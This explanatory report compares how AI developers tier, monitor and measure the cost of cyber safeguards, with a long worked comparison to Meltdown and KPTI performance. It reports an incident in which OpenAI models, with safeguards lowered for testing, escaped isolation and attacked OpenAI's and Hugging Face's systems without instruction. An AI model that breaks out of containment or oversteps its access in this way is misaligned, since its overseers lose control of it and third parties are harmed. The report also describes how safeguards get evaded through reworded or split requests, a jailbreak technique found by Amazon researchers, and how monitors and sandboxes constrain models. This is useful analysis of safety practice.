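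| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on newer general models as well, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | Access to the newest specialised model |

Reviewers may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Paying more doesn't guarantee approval. Lower refusals stay off until an administrator enables them and someone selects them for a request. They cover only systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Customers may not resell the access or build it into their own products, although OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate programme that lets approved partners do so.

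In return, OpenAI requires better security from users. Since September 2026, individuals in the scheme have had to log in with a hardware key, a small device that protects against thieves who trick people into typing their passwords. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber must pass a check of their security setup and connect from approved addresses. OpenAI also monitors use and requires legal attestations. Anthropic had planned something similar in 2024, when it proposed to vet partners on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work. It described the vetting as a compensating control, meaning a protection that replaces the one Anthropic removes.

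Blue removes the system that screens security requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses many of them because of its own training. On the advanced requests above, Blue raised the model's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which those requests didn't test. For advanced work, nearly all of the difference comes from giving the user another model.

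*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which described the scheme in May, lists credential theft, hiding in a victim's system, spreading malware and attacking third parties as things OpenAI would still block. But OpenAI's showcase for GPT-5.6-Cyber in August included a tool that gets round a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. A security tester could use the tool to show a client a weakness, and a criminal could use it to take over someone's accounts. The difference is whether the computer's owner gave permission, which the model usually can't check.

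A rating of the user can draw on information that isn't in the request, such as a verified identity, an employer and a record of past behaviour. It can also lead to more restrictions. OpenAI, for example, makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky. The obvious ways to cheat are to steal an approved account, set up a plausible company or bribe an employee of a real one. Hardware keys help against account theft but do little about the other two.

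A trustworthy user doesn't make a model trustworthy, even when that user is the model's developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in 2026, when the company had reduced the safeguards on its own models to test their hacking abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, so reducing them for its own testing seems to have made a large difference.

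### What the user asks for

Rating the task means assessing each request, or each action an AI agent takes. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, runs classifiers over the traffic and looks for abuse afterwards. On a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before any classifiers were applied.

This rating can limit the capability loss to very specific tasks. For example, the same model can help a lawyer and refuse a hacker. However, dangerous tasks are rare, so even a good classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose that 100 out of a million tasks are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless tasks. It flags 99 dangerous tasks and 9,999 harmless ones, called *false positives*. The strict tier then holds about 1% of all tasks instead of 0.01%. If strict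 treatment costs 10 times as much as ordinary treatment, the added cost is about 9.1% instead of 0.09%.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might produce false positives that interrupt work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, especially when an agent had been running for a long time. In ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but an interruption stops software that calls the model directly.

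A user's purpose is also hard to judge from the text of a request. OpenAI illustrated this in May with a request to write a working attack for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack. When the user then asked it to try the attack on a live website, it declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. OpenAI was rating both the task and the user, and riskier tasks required a more trusted user.

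People can manipulate a task rating without forged documents by rewording a request, describing a real attack as an exercise, or splitting the work into innocent-looking steps spread over several conversations. In response, OpenAI has made its safeguards consider more than one conversation at a time, particularly for risky accounts. This helps only if the attacker uses one account, and it requires the company to keep and examine more of what people write.

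### Where the model acts

The same coding agent can do much more damage on a power company's control network than on a student's laptop. Rating the setting means assessing what the model can read, change or connect to, how heavily people rely on it, and whether anyone could stop or undo a mistake in time. Most of this is visible in permissions and network settings, so raters don't have to guess what the user wants.

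Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings mostly works this way, although it also requires the model to have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. The company expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It may later apply to governments and other high-stakes users. While the risk is only just plausible, Anthropic thinks a developer could rely mainly on evidence that the model can't do serious harm. As this becomes harder to show, Anthropic recommends dividing up access, reviewing code, monitoring the model's behaviour and gathering evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive.

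After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also sorted its own research by setting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It applied the strictest security to work with Astra, specialised cyber models and anything else related to cybersecurity, so that no single break-in there should be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

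OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which it had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its biggest training runs because it thought these were the riskiest. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use of tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use, so the choice of settings matters. OpenAI's first choice was too narrow, and other developers who rank their settings before they have had an accident seem likely to make the same mistake.

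OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later divided the safeguards among three settings. For research, it emphasizes keeping models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running untrusted code. It emphasizes alignment tests and close monitoring for use inside the company, and preventing misuse and misalignment at scale for public release.

A deployment can become riskier without anyone deciding to make it so. Someone gives an agent a password to save time, or a team stops checking its suggestions because they have been right for months. The sandbox may also have a security hole, as OpenAI discovered. A manager who wants to avoid the strict tier can call a live system a pilot, or split one powerful agent into four less powerful ones that pass work to each other. An auditor should check the agents' combined permissions rather than rely on the description in the application form.

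Sometimes users are the best judges of their own risk. Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for the small number of people, such as journalists and activists, whom sophisticated spyware might target. It blocks most types of message attachment, turns off some web features and rejects video calls from strangers. Users turn it on themselves and can turn it off again. Hardly anyone would use it without believing they were at risk, because protection is its only benefit and it makes the phone less convenient. It misses people who don't know they are targets.

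An AI assistant could offer a similar choice. A lawyer might switch off web access while the assistant reads a client's files, so that instructions hidden on a web page can't make it send the files to someone else.

### Who bears the cost

In industry, dangerous sites usually pay for the extra safety measures. A refinery buys an additional shutdown valve, for example, and a nearby bakery doesn't need to. Trusted access reverses this by giving the public the restricted model and exempting the people who do the most hazardous work from some of the restrictions.

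The two arrangements work in opposite directions because they deal with different dangers. A refinery is dangerous because of what is on the site, and inspectors know where to find it. Misuse comes from a few people among millions of users, and they will say whatever gets them into the less restricted group. A strict tier only for attackers would therefore be empty, so the developer has to restrict everyone and then lift the restrictions for people it can check.

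Restricting an ability to vetted users is reasonable if few honest users need it and most of those who do can prove who they are. Suppose a million people use a model, and 1,000 of them need advanced hacking help for honest reasons. If the developer vets 800 of these, the other 200 go without, which is 0.02% of all users. Suppose instead that the restriction affects ordinary debugging, which 300,000 users need. Vetting 80% of them would be an enormous job, and 60,000 people would still go without.

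The restrictions also burden some honest users more than others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A large security company can apply for Daybreak Red, but an independent researcher ordinarily can't. OpenAI expected in February that many capable models would soon be widely available, including some that anyone can download. If attackers can use those models instead, the restrictions will prevent fewer attacks while still burdening honest users.

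For accidents and for models that act against instructions, the industrial arrangement makes more sense. The operator of a power network knows that it runs one, and it can isolate the agent, monitor it and require approval for its actions. Requiring the same for every student's coding assistant would be far more burdensome and protect very little. Lockdown Mode can be voluntary because it protects the same person it inconveniences, but much of the harm from a blackout would fall on people other than the operator, so a regulator may still need to require these precautions.

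High-stakes users also face restrictions, though different ones from the public's. A company in Daybreak Red gets fewer refusals but takes on hardware keys, approved addresses, monitoring and limits on where it may use the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a further safeguard: training the specialised model to stay within the scope that the researchers have set.

### Rating five deployments

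A developer still has to decide how to combine the four ratings. If a high rating on any one were enough, nearly every use of a leading model would be in the strict tier. Averaging the ratings is worse, because a low rating for a trustworthy user could then offset a high rating for a dangerous setting.

It is better to separate misuse by people from harmful actions by the model, as OpenAI did for Astra. Suppose the developer keeps refusals on for every model past a misuse threshold, unless it has vetted the user. It then puts a deployment in the strict tier if either of these is true:

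1. The developer has relaxed the refusals.
2. The model's own actions could cause severe harm before anyone could stop or reverse them.

The strict tier requires isolation from other networks, monitoring of every action, secure logins and human approval before anything irreversible. Here is how the rule would work for five invented deployments, with "high" meaning more cause for concern:

| Deployment | Capability | User | Task | Setting | Tier |
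|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot runs on a Critical model and helps strangers with recipes and homework | High | High | Low | Low | Ordinary |
| A bank's vetted security team uses a cyber model to attack a sealed-off copy of its payment system | High | Low | High | Low | Strict |
| A small, older model moves and cancels operations in a hospital's schedule | Low | Low | Low | High | Strict |
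| An AI company's agent fixes bugs in the code that trains its next model | High | Low | Low | High | Strict |
| An unvetted volunteer asks a Critical model to write attacks on open-source software that she maintains | High | High | High | Low | Ordinary |

Sorting by capability alone would misplace three of the five deployments. It would put the chatbot and the volunteer's deployment in the strict tier and leave out the hospital's, where an old model with the wrong permissions could cancel an urgent operation. Sorting by task alone would also misplace three, because changing a schedule and fixing a bug both sound routine.

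The user rating misclassifies all five deployments. It flags the two that strangers use and clears the three in which trusted people have given a model a lot of freedom. It is useful for deciding who may use a model without refusals, but it is a poor guide to how closely to monitor the model afterwards.

Rating by setting does best here, with one mistake, though five invented cases can't show how often each rating would fail in practice. It gets the bank wrong because the sealed-off copy may not really be sealed off. OpenAI's researchers also had controls meant to isolate their models. If the bank's controls fail, a model with relaxed refusals that is skilled at breaking into computers will have access to the bank's network, so the team should work under the strict rules even though the setting looks safe.

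The volunteer's case is uncomfortable because her request is legitimate and her software may run on millions of computers, yet the developer can't tell her from someone who wants to attack them. The model refuses her request, and she can apply for Daybreak Blue. If she wants the newest models to refuse less, she would ordinarily have to join an organisation that has Daybreak Red.

An easier option for the hospital is to let the model propose changes but not make them. The deployment can then move to the ordinary tier, but it has to move back if staff start approving every proposal without checking it.

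## Measuring what a mitigation costs in computing

A developer that has put some deployments in a strict tier still has to measure how much capability the extra mitigations remove. Computer engineers had to measure a mitigation's effect on speed in a hurry in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors going back to at least 2010. The main fix, kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), made a few test programs several times slower and had no measurable effect on others. Engineers tested it thoroughly enough to explain the difference.

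### How Meltdown works

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware and memory. To read a file or send a message, a program makes a request to the kernel, called a *system call*. The kernel's memory can contain passwords and data from every program, so the processor should block ordinary programs from reading it.

Meltdown gets round the refusal by exploiting a shortcut. To save time, processors start on later instructions before they have finished earlier ones, and discard the results if it turns out that the instructions should not have run. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, showed that the discarded work leaves traces:

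1. A program clears 256 blocks of its own memory from the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read very quickly.
2. It tries to read one byte of kernel memory, which has 256 possible values, and to load the block with that number.
3. The processor carries out both instructions before it has finished checking permission. If the byte is 84, block 84 goes into the cache.
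4. The check fails and the processor discards the byte, but block 84 stays in the cache.
5. The program times how long each block takes to read. Block 84 is the fastest, so the secret byte was 84.

The attack read up to 503 kilobytes a second, enough to copy a gigabyte in 33 minutes. It doesn't depend on a software bug, so even a flawless operating system was exposed. It also worked on cloud machines, where customers who shared a kernel could read each other's data.

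### What KPTI does

A processor finds data in memory by looking up addresses in *page tables*. Before 2018, a program's page tables usually also listed the kernel's memory, marked as off-limits, because this made switching between the program and the kernel quick.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)* explains that KPTI uses two sets of page tables. While a program runs, the processor uses a set that omits nearly all kernel memory, which prevents Meltdown from reading that memory. The processor switches to the full set for each system call and switches back afterwards.

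The switching takes time. In *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019) found that a round trip to the kernel took less than 100 processor cycles without KPTI and at least 400–500 with it. The direct cost to a program therefore depends on how often it makes the trip:

direct cost = system calls per second × extra cycles per call ÷ processor cycles per second

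If each call takes 400 extra cycles on a 2.4 GHz processor, 10,000 calls a second would take up 0.17% of the processor's time, and a million would take up 17%.

KPTI also slows the processor indirectly. Looking up an address is slow, so the processor keeps a cache of recent translations. On older systems, every switch between the two sets of tables empties this cache, and the processor has to look up the same addresses again. Many processors have a feature called PCID (process-context identifiers) that labels each translation with the set it belongs to, so the cache can keep translations from both sets. For a short file read, PCID cut the extra time spent on lost translations from 700 cycles to 30. But when a program released a medium-sized block of memory, KPTI slowed the operation by 18% without PCID and by 53% with it, because removing a labelled translation takes longer.

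### One mitigation, many prices

Gregg (2018), in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, explored the range of KPTI's overhead at Netflix by running a small program with and without KPTI. The program made system calls at an adjustable rate and could read through 100 megabytes of data between calls to imitate a memory-heavy application. Below 10,000 calls a second per processor, where many Netflix services operate, he expected a performance loss of less than 0.5%. At the highest rates and without PCID, the overhead was more than 800%, and the processor used about half of its cycles to look up address translations.

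At 5,000 calls a second with the 100 megabytes of data, the loss was about 2.1% on older kernels and 0.5% on a newer one that supported PCID. When Gregg turned on huge pages, which are larger blocks of memory that need fewer translations, the loss became a gain of 3%. An unprotected server could presumably use huge pages too and be faster still, so a fair measure of KPTI's overhead requires the same tuning on both.

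Gregg also checked whether the small program could predict the loss for larger ones. For a test of the MySQL database making 75,000 calls a second per processor, the predicted loss was about 4% and the measured loss was 5%. For an application under a stress test, the predicted loss was less than 12% but the measured loss was 25%. Lost translations slowed that application more than they slowed the small program, which nobody would have known without testing the application itself.

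Ren and colleagues instead timed the kernel's own operations. They built a set of tests, called LEBench, from the operations that popular applications use most, such as reading files and creating processes. They ran it on 36 versions of Linux on the same server, repeating each measurement 10,000 times. With PCID turned on, KPTI slowed the tests by 22% on average. The worst affected were receiving a message (63%) and reading a file (59%).

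The 22% slowdown applies only to the kernel's work, and most applications spend only part of their time in the kernel. In the same study, that share was 3% for the data-processing system Spark, 17% for the PostgreSQL database and 41% for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. If kernel work became 22% slower and nothing else changed, Spark would slow by about 0.7%, PostgreSQL by 3.7% and Redis by 9%. These are rough estimates, because each application uses its own mix of system calls.

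Database engineers measured the loss for PostgreSQL directly. On 2 January 2018, just before the details of Meltdown became public, Freund (2018) wrote *heads up* to warn other PostgreSQL developers about the coming fix. He had 16 simulated clients query a database on a single laptop processor. A few weeks later, 2ndQuadrant's *PostgreSQL Meltdown Benchmarks* reported longer tests on a server, which ran small transactions for 30 minutes to an hour and used databases of several sizes.

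| PostgreSQL workload | Test | Loss with PCID | Loss without PCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only queries | Freund | 7% | 16% |
| Trivial queries, close to the worst case | Freund | 17% | 23% |
| Small transactions | 2ndQuadrant | 1–5% | 10–15% |
| Complex analysis | 2ndQuadrant | 1–5% | Up to 20% |
| Small transactions on data too large for memory | 2ndQuadrant | Negligible | Negligible |

The last row is close to zero because the database spends most of its time waiting for the disk. Freund measured larger losses partly because his clients ran on the same machine as the database. Over a real network, each query would take longer, so the extra time in the kernel would be a smaller share of the total.

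The same loss can also matter more to one company than another. 2ndQuadrant pointed out that many servers already use 70–80% of their processing power at peak times. The 30% loss that some early tests suggested would leave such servers with no spare capacity, while a 5% loss should be manageable.

The available figures for web servers measure the combined effect of 11 changes that had slowed Linux, of which KPTI was only one. Ren and colleagues sent 100,000 requests to each of two popular web servers, Apache and Nginx, over 100 simultaneous connections. Reversing all 11 changes made Apache up to 33% faster and Nginx up to 34% faster, but the average gains across all versions of Linux were 6.5% and 10%. One of the other changes was a debugging feature that developers had left on by mistake. It slowed the kernel tests by 50% on average, more than twice as much as KPTI, and developers took 11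 months to fix it fully.

### Comparing like with like

A before-and-after test can also pick up the effects of unrelated changes. At the University at Buffalo, Simakov, Innus and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications*, timed scientific programs on a small cluster before and after installing a new kernel with fixes for Meltdown and Spectre. Spectre is a related group of flaws that exploit a processor's wrong guesses about which instructions come next. Programs that mostly calculate slowed by 2–3% on one machine and 5–11% across two. But some simple memory operations became more than 10% faster, possibly because of unrelated changes in the new kernel, which could also have slowed other tests.

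It is better to keep the same kernel and turn only the mitigation on and off. Even then, "off" may not mean what it seems to. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, started with all the protections off on a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and added them one at a time. Tests that relied heavily on the kernel, such as opening network connections or writing a file one byte at a time, slowed by 15–50% with everything on. KPTI had little effect on two programs that mostly calculate, one blurring an image and the other training a small neural network. Both became much slower, however, after the laboratory updated the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip:

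| Protections | Image blurring | Neural-network training |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel protections and new microcode | 21% slower | 16% slower |
| New microcode only | 19% slower | 15% slower |

An engineer who updated the microcode first and then switched the kernel protections on and off would correctly find that the protections have almost no effect on performance. But the test would miss the slowdown from the microcode update, which accounts for most of the slowdown from the whole package.

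The results also vary from run to run, sometimes by as much as the effect being measured. Simakov and colleagues ran most tests about 20 times before the update and 50 times after it. The average time for one file test on two machines rose from 371 seconds to 377, but individual runs typically varied by 12 seconds before the update and 20 after, so the increase could easily have been chance. For a chemistry program on two machines, the average rose by 11%, from 58.4 to 65.0 seconds, and the standard deviation rose from 1.05 to 4.16 seconds. A slow run, two standard deviations above the average, would therefore have gone from 60.5 seconds to 73.3, an increase of 21%, which is the more relevant figure for work with a deadline.

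Prout and colleagues reported only the fastest of several runs, and Ren and colleagues also selected low values. This selection removes interference from other programs and gives a cleaner estimate of how much the mitigation itself slows a program, but it leaves out the slow runs.

Percentages also need checking, because they depend on how they are calculated. On the Buffalo cluster, the time to create and open many small files on a local disk rose from 3.8 to 6.7 seconds. The paper lists this as a 56% difference because it divides by the average of the two times. Dividing by the original time gives an increase of 76%. Similarly, Freund's 17% loss is a fall in queries per second, which means each query took 20% longer.

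### When the hardware changes

In 2018 an administrator could reasonably have concluded that protecting a busy kernel slowed it a lot, but a few years later that was no longer true of new machines. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) tested eight Intel and AMD processors released from 2014 to 2021. He started with Linux's default protections against Meltdown, Spectre and later, similar flaws, and turned them off one after another. The noise was often as large as the effect, so he repeated each test until the 95% confidence interval was small.

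On LEBench, the total overhead fell from more than 30% on the older Intel processors to less than 3% on the latest ones. KPTI alone accounted for about 10% on the older processors, less than half of the 22% that Ren and colleagues found with an earlier version of the same tests. The different processors and kernels may explain the gap. Newer processors no longer read kernel memory before checking permission, so Linux doesn't use KPTI on them. They also no longer need to clear their internal buffers each time the kernel hands control back to a program, which took about 500 cycles.

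The overhead barely changed for JavaScript, the language of most interactive web pages. On the Octane 2 test in the Firefox browser, it stayed at around 20% on both old and new processors. A browser runs scripts from websites that shouldn't have access to each other's data, and one form of Spectre can make the processor read past the end of a list and into someone else's data. Firefox prevents this with an extra instruction before each access to a list, which makes the processor wait until the list's length is available. This adds about 4% overhead, and similar checks on other kinds of data add about 6%. Much of the rest came from a setting that blocks another flaw, Speculative Store Bypass, by stopping the processor from reusing recently written data early. All the processors Behrens tested still needed these protections.

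Newer hardware had therefore removed the slowdown from entering and leaving the kernel, but not the slowdown inside the browser. Behrens also turned on the Speculative Store Bypass setting for programs that mostly calculate. It slowed one by as much as 34%, and the slowdown was generally worse on newer processors. With the default protections, the same programs had lost almost no speed. A developer should repeat its measurements after changing the hardware, or it may give up a protection to avoid a slowdown that no longer exists.

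### Who pays under Linux

Linux limits the slowdown from KPTI first by checking at startup whether the processor model is vulnerable to Meltdown and using KPTI only if it is. AMD processors don't have the flaw, so they avoid the slowdown. To measure this slowdown, Phoronix forced KPTI on for an AMD desktop processor in *The "What If" Performance Cost To Kernel Page Table Isolation*. Databases and network software became measurably slower, with no added protection against Meltdown, while games hardly changed.

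For the Speculative Store Bypass setting, Linux relies on the program instead. The flaw is hard to exploit and the setting is expensive, so by default most programs run without it and those that want it can ask for it. (Firefox got it automatically until Linux relaxed the default in 2022.)

Administrators can also override the defaults. Starting the computer with the option `nopti` turns off KPTI, and `mitigations=off` turns off all the protections of this kind. Both options are blunt, and an administrator who wants something in between would have to study more than a dozen flaws and decide about each one.

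Linux 6.17, released in 2025, added *attack vector controls*, which let the administrator describe how people use the machine instead. Torvalds accepted them in *Merge tag 'x86_bugs_for_v6.17_rc1'*, where he wrote that they would give "back some performance to the users". Their developer, an AMD engineer named Kaplan, explained in *Attack vector controls (part 2)*, a message to other kernel developers, that many users don't know the details of each flaw but are likely to understand what their own system is for. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* describes five kinds of attack. In the table, a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the host is the real computer that runs it.

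| Kind of attack | What happens | When an administrator could turn the protection off |
|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | A program steals data from the kernel | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| User-to-user | A program steals data from another program | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| Guest-to-host | A virtual machine steals data from the host | No untrusted virtual machines run on it |
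| Guest-to-guest | A virtual machine steals data from another one | No untrusted virtual machines, or only one virtual machine |
| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine spies on work that shares its processor core | Untrusted work never shares a core with other work |

All the protections are on by default, but Linux doesn't turn off core sharing, which would be necessary to block some cross-thread attacks. Meltdown belongs only to the first row, user-to-kernel. *x86/pti* (Kaplan, 2025) therefore specifies that turning off user-to-kernel protection also turns off KPTI, the defense against Meltdown, unless the administrator has separately forced it on. A flaw that belongs to several rows stays blocked as long as the protection for at least one of them is on.

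The first two rows have the same condition, and a machine that runs untrusted programs needs both protections. Kaplan (2025), in *Documentation/x86*, explains that the protections are separate because kernel developers control the code inside the kernel and may find other ways to make it safer. They don't control everyone else's programs.

When researchers discover a new flaw, kernel developers assign it to the relevant rows, so administrators usually don't have to change their settings. But this also means that a mistake about who uses a machine can leave it open to flaws that nobody has found yet.

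### A shared cloud host

Suppose a company rents virtual machines to strangers. It needs the guest-to-host and guest-to-guest protections. It also needs full cross-thread protection, unless it already keeps different customers off the same core. If only the company's own software runs outside the virtual machines, it could turn off the first two rows:

`mitigations=auto,nosmt,no_user_kernel,no_user_user`

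Here `auto` turns on the standard protections, `nosmt` stops core sharing on processors where a flaw requires it, and the last two terms turn off the protections against untrusted programs.

The company probably shouldn't use those last two terms. Behrens found that the host's default protections changed the speed of work inside a virtual machine by no more than about 3% in either direction, which was within the noise. Such work rarely involves the host, so there is little to gain. If a customer did break out of a virtual machine, the host's kernel would also be easier to attack. (Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so customers can still pay for KPTI inside it, depending on what they run.)

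The answer is clearer if the company rents out containers, which are isolated groups of programs that share the host's kernel. Strangers' programs then use the same kernel directly, and both user protections have to stay on. The company can work out how many extra servers it needs to make up for the lost speed:

extra servers = current servers × loss ÷ (1 − loss)

With 1,000 busy servers, the company would need 53 more to make up for a 5% loss and 205 more to make up for a 17% loss. It could reduce these numbers by running containers on its newer processors, which don't need KPTI, and using the old ones for jobs that involve only its own code.

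### A single-user computing node

A scientist might be the only user of a machine that runs simulations, with no virtual machines and no programs from people she doesn't trust. The Linux documentation suggests that users of such a system consider turning off the user-to-kernel and user-to-user protections, and she could use `mitigations=off`.

How much time turning off the protections saves depends on the simulation. If it behaves like the image-blurring test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a job that took 100 hours before 2018 takes 121 hours with all the protections on. Turning them off in the kernel only reduces that to 119 hours, because the microcode update causes most of the slowdown. Prout and colleagues warn that even a closed system with trusted users may need the update to fix some other problem, so the remaining 19 hours are hard to recover.

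If her work consists mainly of opening thousands of small files, the saving could be much larger, as the Buffalo test suggests. She can measure it by timing a typical job several times with the protections on and several times with them off. If she would save only two hours in 121, turning them off would hardly be worth it, because she would have to remember to turn them back on before giving a student an account.

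## Measuring what AI safeguards cost

An engineer can switch KPTI on and off on one machine and measure the difference in speed. The nearest equivalent in AI is Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released on 1 September, confirms that they have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If the two score differently on a test with the same settings, the difference comes from either the safeguards or chance.

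### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, much as in OpenAI's trusted access scheme. In June, Anthropic gave it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and security teams and life scientists can now apply through two verification programmes. Vetting in one field doesn't remove the safeguards in the other. In June, for example, Anthropic announced plans to lift the biology safeguards for biologists but leave the cybersecurity ones in place. Large business customers can also use Mythos indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs, but they can't give the model other work.

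A cybersecurity request to Fable goes through up to three steps:

1. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model reads the conversation and decides, together with the probe's result, whether to block it.
3. If it blocks the exchange, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

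The second step is a safeguard classifier, and the third is a *fallback*, which sends flagged requests to a different and usually weaker model. Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5. Developers who connect to Fable directly have to set up the fallback themselves.

Some harmless requests are blocked deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, because a harmful request is harder to disguise if it has to look clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

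The capability cost depends on how often the classifiers step in and on how much worse the replacement is:

loss in task success = share of tasks flagged × (main model's success rate − fallback's success rate)

The success rates here are for the flagged tasks. If the classifiers flag 10% of tasks, and Fable would complete 60% of those and the fallback 40%, the overall success rate falls by 2 percentage points. If the system refused the flagged tasks instead of using the fallback, it would fall by 6.

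### Five points on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer, many of them in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up graphics-chip code. Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of them and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. The safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 points, or about one in twelve of the tasks Mythos completed. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, scored 52.3%, so the safeguards removed more than half of the lead Fable would otherwise have had over it.

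Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos and 15 times with Fable, and estimates the standard error of each score at 1.6 to 2 points. When the two scores have standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points, the five-point gap between them has a standard error of √(1.9² + 1.6²), or about 2.5 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0 to 10 points. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably narrow the range. The capability loss is probably real, but five points is a rough estimate of its size.

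Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", in a launch-page footnote quoted by the blogger paddo in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). The blogger points out that the benchmark doesn't cover cybersecurity, so customers were losing performance on work the safeguards were never meant to affect. That complaint is fair, although a task in another area can still involve steps that look like hacking. The word "earlier" also suggests that the tested safeguards were less accurate than the ones customers later got, in which case 5.1 points overstates the current performance loss.

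How a tester scores a blocked task can matter more than the safeguards themselves. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable zero whenever the safeguards intervened, which overstates the loss for a customer who would have received an answer from Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about outside tests of Fable 5, gives an extreme example from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The first figure is closer to what a student using the app would experience and the second to what a developer without a fallback would get, but neither is the score of the underlying model.

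Outside testers also found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on every task in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Hackers do similar work when they don't have a program's source code, which probably explains why the classifiers reacted. The score listed for Fable 5 is therefore Opus 4.8's score.

### From June to November

Fable 5 came out on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate would have varied widely between users. Someone planning a holiday would hardly ever trigger one. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, however, so a biologist paying for Fable would rarely have got it for her main work.

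Another safeguard, which limited help with developing advanced AI models, was invisible to users at first. Anthropic said it affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After complaints, Anthropic said it would switch to a visible fallback. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Even if that is true, users can't report a false positive they don't know about, and an outside tester can't tell a hidden safeguard from a model that is bad at the task. By 11 June, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 described the safeguard as a fallback to an Opus model.

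The next day Anthropic withdrew both models after the US government applied export controls to them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a stricter classifier that blocked this technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

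Mercor, a company that runs its own AI benchmarks, tested Fable before and after the change:

| Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from records of a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional office work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging. The average loss across the three rows is about 7 points, which isn't representative of any of them. Other changes to the service could have contributed, but the pattern fits Anthropic's warning about debugging.

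Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. It described the work that the Amazon technique unlocked as routine defence. If so, the stricter classifier blocked a lot of useful debugging to stop something that attackers could get elsewhere. It may also have stopped more dangerous variations, and it helped get the model back on sale, but the protection was much less impressive than "99%" sounds.

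Anthropic later made the safeguards less intrusive. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten its rules for what counts as harmless biology, asked experts to comment on them, and used the result to generate new training data. Fable could then answer everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, which helped patients a great deal, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still triggered fallbacks, so drug developers gained very little.

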